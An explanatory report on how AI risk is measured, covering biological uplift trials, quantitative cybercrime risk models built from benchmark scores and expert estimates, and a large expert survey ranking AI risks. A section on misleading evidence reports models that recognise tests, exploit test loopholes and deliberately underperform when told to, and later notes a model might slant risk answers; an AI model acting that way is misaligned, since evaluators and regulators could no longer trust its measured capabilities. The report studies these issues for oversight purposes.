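The early studies of biological uplift asked people to make plans on paper. In early 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. The two groups' plans received similar ratings. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but differences this small could be due to chance. The models in both studies are now long out of date. RAND's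 teams used public chatbots that refused some requests, while OpenAI supplied a less restricted version of its model.

Anthropic also found no evidence of a benefit in 2024, when it tested people on basic laboratory procedures. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) contrasts that result with a later test, in which participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its usual protections. People with the newer models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the mistakes that expert graders considered important. Participants did not have to find materials or carry out any part of the plan.

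When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections aimed at CBRN weapons, including automatic systems that check requests and answers and can block dangerous information. The company called the decision precautionary. After testing, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to build such weapons, though it had not shown that the model would enable a beginner to build one. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers also released new models with extra safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

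Reporters can easily turn "we cannot rule this out" into "this is happening". The developers could no longer rule out a danger, which is a weaker finding than discovering one. It can still be a good reason to act when safeguards impose little burden compared with the possible harm.

AISI later reported that non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recreating a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but odds are the ratio of successes to failures, not the probability of success. If 20 in 100 people succeed without AI, for instance, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which means that 54 in 100 succeed with AI. That is 2.7 times as many people, which is still a large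 effect. The ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the success rates only when success is rare.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

None of these results settled whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

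The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals without instructions, and a list of supplies that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Four people with AI (5.2% of their group) and five people without it (6.6%) finished all three.

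Nearly everyone had expected more successes. Converted from percentages to people, the expectations and the result look like this:

| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 31 | 14 |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 21 | 9 |
| Observed | 4 | 5 |

The group with AI did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the other group. But so few people succeeded that if two more with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been about 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both 1 (AI makes no difference) and 2 (AI doubles the success rate). The trial therefore doesn't show uplift on its main measure, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial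 with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at least somewhat was about 86%. These figures deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.4 estimate also applies to a typical single task, not to completing the whole sequence.

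The trial is more informative about absolute numbers. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI between about ten fewer and seven more successes per hundred people using it. The forecasters had expected 15 more. Under these conditions, mid-2025 models evidently did not enable large numbers of beginners to complete the work, though they may have doubled a small number of successes.

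AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the 77 people with AI, 53 succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 42 of the 76 without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also got further in the tasks they did not finish. In a real attempt, someone with more than the study's eight weeks might eventually complete those tasks.

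The cell-growing result is also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult for people who had never watched an expert do it, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. This supports Jia and colleagues' position on basic skills. However, the other core tasks were harder than expected, so experience may still be an important barrier to completing the whole sequence.

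It's hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the help a real attacker would get. The participants had a working laboratory, did not need to buy materials or hide their work, and did the tasks separately rather than joining them into one project. On the other hand, many of them may not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might persist longer and learn to ask better questions.

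### Evidence after the trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published. But a new analysis of the old trial gives a reason to expect a different result with newer models. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing the work by hand.

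Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But the notebooks show that many people requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method at their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but 21% of the original 56, so the original count made failure at the hands-on work look more common than it was.

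Poor advice was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers accept that the people with the wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 2026 result makes greater uplift more plausible, but it comes from a capability evaluation and doesn't measure uplift, since no beginner has tried to follow the improved advice in a laboratory.

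The evidence for uplift is already strong for work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biological questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Like the laboratory trial, this study used mostly mid-2025 models, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

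The study by Zhang and colleagues also has weaknesses. It involved only 57 people, ten of whom answered most kinds of question, alternating between working with and without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so practice using AI could raise the novices' scores further. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

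Developers are now also concerned about expert users. In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists trained to doctoral level. Those who used the model earned about 64% of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic then launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. It explained that sophisticated users can disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research, and cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A trial with undergraduates can't reveal much about how far AI would help those states. Most of the organisations best placed to test this are developers and government institutes.

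A legislator can conclude from the biological evidence that AI can substantially help beginners with planning and analysis, but nobody has shown that it lets many of them complete the laboratory work. The evidence on laboratory work comes from models that companies have since replaced. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a common limit on biological risk for all developers, but concluded that the available evidence was too thin to support a defensible number.

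### How the evidence can mislead

Tests often look artificial, with an invented company, unusually tidy files and a task that leads straight to something forbidden. If a model notices this and behaves differently, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they also exploit loopholes in tests. A model that hides an ability scores too low, while one that finds the answers in a badly protected file scores too high.

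AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform when a tester tells them to, but in its 2025 report it had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The laboratory result shows that these models have the ability, but not whether they will use it without being told to. That question matters most for loss of control, where the model's own behaviour is the hazard.

Testers can make their scenarios more like real use, remove obvious signs of a test and compare results with and without those signs. They can also read the record of what the model did instead of relying on the score. These checks catch only the signs testers thought of, so developers have to keep watching models after release. A model is somewhat less likely to detect that an uplift trial is a test, because it is answering a real beginner who wants help with a real task.

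**Saturated benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to test different models. It is saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities become less useful even earlier, once models outscore human experts. Developers could once cite a score below the experts' as a sign that a model was not dangerous. They lose that evidence when the model scores higher, but the higher score doesn't show that the danger is real. Published questions also leak. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found some test questions in full online, and the researchers stopped using one benchmark early.

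Private questions and harder tests help for a while. In a METR article, a member of the laboratory trial's team proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean for real users. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the article's range of about $0.4 million to $2.9 million for leading biology benchmarks. Time is the bigger problem, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. A delayed result is still useful if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, but it comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

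Developers carry out many of the tests on their own models, and choose which to run and which results to publish. Anterola and colleagues point out that when a company relies on private tests, outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed the company's danger threshold. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to find it safe, though it may also gain from making the product sound formidable. Organisations that work on biosecurity have their own reasons to find the danger serious. These incentives don't show that a particular result is wrong, but they give readers a reason to check who paid for it.

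AI companies fund some of the independent testing of AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, helped to fund the Active Site trial. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on some aspects of the design. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Companies probably ought to pay to examine the risks they create, but the laboratory will need rules that stop its funders from choosing what it studies or delaying its results.

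The trial shows how researchers can limit a funder's influence. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began, and their analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the assignment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. These precautions make it hard to adjust a result afterwards, but they can't prevent a funder from supporting only the studies it likes.

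A detailed account of what a model got right and where a beginner got stuck could serve as a guide for an attacker. AISI therefore withholds the details of its most sensitive tests, and the Active Site trial's advisory board considered the risks of publication before the paper appeared. Withholding details prevents other scientists from checking for mistakes. The reanalysis of the trial changed the explanation for many of the failures by drawing on participants' conversations and notebooks, which readers of the published percentages would not have seen.

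Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. Researchers could publish the number of participants, the comparison group, the measures and the uncertainty, and reserve the biological content for vetted reviewers at a government institute or another laboratory. The public would still have to trust those reviewers, but a parliamentary committee could at least ask whether anyone outside the company had seen the full results, and whether that person agreed with the summary.

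## Estimating how large a risk is

Once assessors have shown that a harm could happen, they must estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Terms such as "high risk" don't help legislators much, because one expert may use them for a chance of one in ten and another for one in a thousand. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with aviation. The American regulator requires failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which gives manufacturers a number to design for. Some recent AI laws define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, so assessors increasingly need estimates in those units.

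### Fault trees and event trees

Risk modelling means setting out the pathway to a harm as a series of events and putting a probability on each one. Engineers developed it for machines whose worst failures happened too rarely for past cases to show how likely they were. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

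A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its emergency cooling if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply to the pumps fails. In this invented example, each pump fails one time in 100 and the power supply fails one time in 1,000. The pumps are joined by an AND gate, because both have to fail, and the chance of that is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. The power supply joins the tree through an OR gate, because either cause is enough, and this brings the chance of losing cooling to about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the power supply, so a third pump would make very little difference.

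An event tree works forwards from the first mishap. For example, after a pipe bursts, the emergency cooling either works or fails. If it fails, the containment building either holds or leaks. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the cooling fails 11 times in 10,000 (the result of the fault tree) and the building leaks one time in ten. Radioactive material would then escape about once in nine million years.

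Engineers can estimate this figure before any escape happens, because pumps, pipes and power supplies fail often enough for them to count the failures. Few such records exist for the misuse of AI, so risk modellers have to fill many of the gaps with expert judgment.

### The harm formula

Cybercrime is a good place to start because attacks are common and most of the harm is financial. Murray and his colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, use this formula:

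expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

It resembles the marginal risk formula of Anterola and colleagues, but it splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. AI could increase the first by drawing in newcomers and the second by letting existing criminals work faster. The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of completing each step, because an attacker has to complete them all. For example, a thief who enters a company's network but can't find the valuable files has failed.

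Suppose 100 criminals each attack ten companies a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack causes $1 million of damage. These figures are invented.

100 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $1 million = $31.25 million a year

Now suppose the criminals start using an AI system that raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 70% and lets each criminal make 15 attempts.

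100 × 15 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $1 million = about $91.9 million a year

The harm has almost tripled, although no single figure has risen by more than half. The extra attempts multiply it by 1.5, and the two easier steps together multiply it by 1.96. AI's marginal risk is the difference between the two results, about $60.6 million a year.

### When the steps are not independent

The first calculation assumes that the success of one step has no bearing on the next, which is rarely true of real attacks. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences and 20% of the time against the half with strong ones. The average for each step is still 50%, but attackers now complete all five steps in 33% of attacks on companies with weak defences and in almost none of the attacks on the rest. The overall success rate is therefore 16.4% instead of 3.1%,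 and the yearly harm without AI is $164 million, more than five times the first answer.

The risk modeller can avoid this mistake by estimating how often each step succeeds once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. An attacker who has got past the first step is probably dealing with a weak company, so the second step succeeds 68% of the time. The remaining steps succeed about 76%, 79% and 80% of the time, and multiplying all five rates gives the correct 16.4%, apart from rounding.

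Dependence between the steps can also reduce the harm. If a clumsy break-in alerts the company's security staff, so that each of the four later steps succeeds only 40% of the time, the overall success rate falls to 1.3% and the harm to $12.8 million.

Murray and colleagues ask their experts for each step's chance of success given that the previous step has succeeded, which deals with this problem if the experts answer the question as intended. They do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although they accept that an attack that works more often would probably attract more criminals. Suppose there is an equal chance of facing 150 criminals with a 5% success rate or 50 criminals with a 1.25% success rate. The averages are still 100 criminals and 3.1%, as in the first example, but the expected harm is 30% higher, at $40.6 million, because the higher success rate occurs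 when there are more criminals.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a six-step method meant to turn an AI model's test score into an estimate of yearly damage. They applied it to cybercrime in a companion paper.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories they considered allowed 560 combinations. They reduced these to nine by favouring attacks that have been common in the past and removing those that were unrealistic, very similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

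The second step is to build a risk model of each scenario from the four factors in the formula. The researchers divide each attack into steps using the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, leaving out any that could not make the attack fail. Dividing the attacks further would give experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer, but a detailed model can leave out routes that an attacker might use. An expert asked simply whether the attacker will get in can consider all of them.

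The third part is the baseline, which is the risk without useful AI. The researchers estimate it from police reports, surveys by security companies and past cases, and an expert reviews each scenario. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, although it was one person's review of one set of estimates.

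The fourth step is to choose measurements that indicate how much an AI model could help an attacker. The researchers considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither covers everything an attacker does. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom, because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could lock the files, but they admit that the fit is poor. They had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, which is central to several scenarios.

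In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the factors. They imagine an AI model that can reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty and estimate, for instance, how many criminal groups would carry out the attack if they had such a model. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They also discussed their answers in an online workshop. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each person in each round, so the human experts assessed only one, a ransomware attack on a small company.

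For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to adopt five different professional backgrounds and answer the same kind of question. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range one expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times with different experts. The results give a range of yearly damage, so a government could estimate how likely the damage is to exceed, for example, $1 billion.

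### Ransomware against a small company

In the scenario the human experts worked on, a criminal group enters the network of a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files, locks the originals and demands money. The baseline assumes ten groups of about ten people, each group making 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time, and a successful one costs the victim about $800,000 on average. That includes $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, since the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay $550,000 and the others pay nothing.

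10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this baseline against other information. It implies that each gang member earns about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which they consider plausible. If everyone in the business earned about the same, ransom payments would total around $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check supports the order of magnitude but can't confirm the individual factors, since twice as many groups with half the success rate would give the same total.

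The researchers then estimated the factors for two levels of AI. The first is the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and the leading OpenAI agent had completed 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The second is an AI model that completes every task. The table gives the most likely values according to the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that completes every task |
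|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds (rough calculation for the two AI columns) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |

The last row is the product of the most likely values for all the steps, including those not in the table. Most of the increase comes from getting into the network, running the malicious program and gaining administrator privileges, since the estimates for later steps hardly change. If 12 groups each made 200 attacks a year, with an 11% chance of success per attack, there would be about 264 successful attacks a year instead of 128. The total damage would roughly double to $211 million, even if the damage per successful attack stayed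 the same.

This doubling is much less certain than it looks in the table. For the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' range for the number of criminal groups is about 4 to 58. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low.

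The benchmark scores in the first AI column, and the damage estimates that depend on them, are also out of date, because developers have released more capable models since October 2025. In principle, an assessor can easily update the estimates by looking up the level of difficulty that a new model has reached, because the experts gave estimates for several levels. But once models score near the maximum on both benchmarks, the researchers will need harder ones and a new round of estimates.

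### The nine scenarios

For seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of October 2025 increased the total risk. The largest relative increase was in the scenario where an amateur diverts invoice payments, because AI can gather information about a target and write a convincing personal email. AI did not consistently help beginners more than professionals, and the main cause of the increase differed between scenarios.

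In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that existing AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may be partly true, but the researchers found another cause in the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the average from a lowest, a most likely and a highest value:

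average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate of an attack's damage ranges from $0.2 million to $10 million, with a most likely value of $1 million. The average is about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.1 million, even though the expert hasn't claimed that a typical attack would do less harm. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

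Human experts make mistakes too. One of the nine gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others just as far from it seemed confident.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Comparisons within a single scenario seem reasonable, because the same method produced all the estimates. Comparisons between scenarios are more likely to mislead, because the narrowed ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

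The researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, without safeguards, which makes the estimates too high if safeguards work. They also don't account for companies using AI to improve their defences. On the other hand, the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and none involves an entirely new type of attack.

Risk estimates also handle very rare disasters poorly. Thirty-one attacks a year at $1 million each produce about the same expected harm as one attack in a thousand years that costs $31 billion, but a government would prepare for the two differently. Experts find it hard to estimate the size and likelihood of extreme events, and may leave them out when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

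### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the facts it depends on. In the earlier example with weak and strong companies, the company's defences would be one fact, with arrows to each of the five steps. Before the attack, the chance that the company is weak is 50%. If the first step succeeds, that chance rises to 80%, because weak companies account for four in five of the successes. The chance that the second step succeeds is then (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 68%.

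Murray and colleagues already use a simple network of this kind to connect the parts of each scenario. A January 2026 proposal by Krystal Jackson and five other researchers uses a larger one to estimate the probability that the threat from AI-assisted attacks has crossed a preset limit. The larger network represents the wider system, including companies' defences and the controls on an AI model, but leaves out the details of a particular attack. Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the model.

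The larger network is better suited to combining different kinds of evidence. A new benchmark score, a red-teaming result or a report of a real attack can each change the probability of one fact, and the network then updates the others. But the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A fact that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs probabilities for eight combinations of answers, while one that depends on ten needs them for 1,024. Experts could hardly estimate that many carefully. A standard network also can't contain loops, which are common in real conflicts. For example, attackers find a weakness, companies repair it, and the attackers try something else.

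The choice between the two depends mostly on the question. A company deciding which part of its systems to protect first needs the steps of a scenario, because they show where an attack is most likely to fail. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a limit may find the broader network more useful. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a third, rougher option, which places likelihood and severity in wide bands, each covering at least a factor of ten. A band is more honest than a figure such as 6.4% when the evidence can't support that much precision.

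### What the workshop left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance did not agree on a best method. The experts expected the field to need several risk models, with different assumptions, for the same danger. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models like this. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of five, yet both might predict that better backups would prevent more of it than staff training, which may be all a government needs to know. But the experts did not settle how to combine the models' results, or how to explain conflicting results to policymakers.

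Dependence between factors was one of the main technical problems. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so estimates for several steps may be too low or too high together. Five factors have ten possible connections between them, and ten factors have 45. Each connection needs its own estimate, and a poor estimate can add more error than it removes. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

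Any set of scenarios also covers only part of the danger. Several participants concluded that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help compare protective measures and show that a risk is large enough to act on, but not that an AI model is safe to release, because the missing scenarios might contain most of the harm. Scenarios probably miss more of the danger from loss of control than from cybercrime, because there are no past cases of loss of control to base them on.

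The participants found no way to test the results fully. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the work is meant to prevent them. Even for ordinary cybercrime, reports of the damage vary widely between sources. The baseline of crime committed without AI will also become harder to measure, because soon few criminals may be working without it.

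Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. They can change one figure at a time to see which ones matter, or compare an expert's estimate for a single step with the result of an uplift trial. The Active Site laboratory trial allowed such a comparison, though in biology rather than cybercrime. Its outcome was unusually hard to predict, but a risk model built on the forecasts of success with AI would have overstated one step by a factor of about five.

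Opinion was divided on simulated experts. Human specialists who understand both AI and a field such as virology are rare and expensive, while a simulated panel can answer thousands of questions. Jackson and colleagues worry that it is circular to ask an AI model how dangerous AI models are. Its answers come from its training data, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Officials may also be less willing to defend a decision based on an AI model's estimate, even if its forecasts are as good as a person's. For now, a legislator who receives a risk estimate should ask how many people, if any, supplied the figures.

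Most of the experts thought that a new fact, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision of the risk model, regardless of any schedule. That requires someone to keep a list of the assumptions behind each figure and watch for evidence against them. The experts doubted that the field has enough people or money to keep up.

A government might reasonably prefer a written judgment to numbers with so many problems, but Murray and colleagues defend the numbers because people can check them and argue about them. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten, and the damage hardly changes, the modellers have to find out what went wrong. A prediction that AI will increase the damage "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

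With explicit numbers, researchers can also see which disagreements matter. For the ransomware baseline, Murray and colleagues found two sources reporting that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% or more do, possibly because respondents described their company's worst attack. Using 56% would raise the estimated yearly damage by only about 18%, whereas assuming 58 criminal groups instead of 4 would raise it about fifteenfold. If researchers can run only one more study of this scenario, they should try to count the groups.

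## Ranking risks against one another

Once a government has estimates for several risks, it has to decide which to deal with first. The usual rule is to multiply the likelihood of each harm by its severity and start with the largest result. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), this is roughly the advice of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management.

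Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and another is certain to kill 5,000. The first has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, so it ranks higher. If its chance is only 0.4%, its expected toll is 4,000 and it ranks lower. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.4% chance from a 1% chance for an event that has never happened. The severity estimate matters just as much. If the first danger would kill 400,000 people instead of a million, it ranks below the certain 5,000 deaths even at a 1% chance.

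### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk or governance. The researchers found them through a database of contacts, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a recommendation, 163 completed the survey. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Nine worked for a leading AI company. The researchers say the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design, had no influence on the data or the analysis.

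The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could include their reasons. They could revise their ratings in two further rounds, in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

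| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
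| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep doing what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined safety tests before release and another a new liability law.

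The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
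| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

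The order of the top five means very little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. The average is also a poor substitute for expected harm, since it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people (level 3), while another has a 50% chance of doing almost no harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of killing at least a million people (level 5). Both have an average severity of 3, but the second has an expected toll of at least 500,000. Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe would have put false information below AI systems that pursue their own goals, which had a chance of about 17%.

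The researchers also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they knew the subject. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose that category. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen risks they had heard a lot about, or harms that the severity scale does not fully capture.

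### Adding up the percentages

If each of the 24 risks has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 catastrophes is at most 0.95^24, or about 29%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 71% or higher.

1 − 0.95²⁴ = about 71%

Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%, the same calculation gives 89%.

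But the risks are not independent, and one event can fall under several categories, as the AI agent's break-in did. If a developer rushes out an untested model to beat a rival and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. With a 5% chance for each danger, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26% if the 24 categories described six independent dangers, but 5% if they all described the same event. The experts' figures imply a combined chance of at least 12%, because it can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the 18 risks above 10%.

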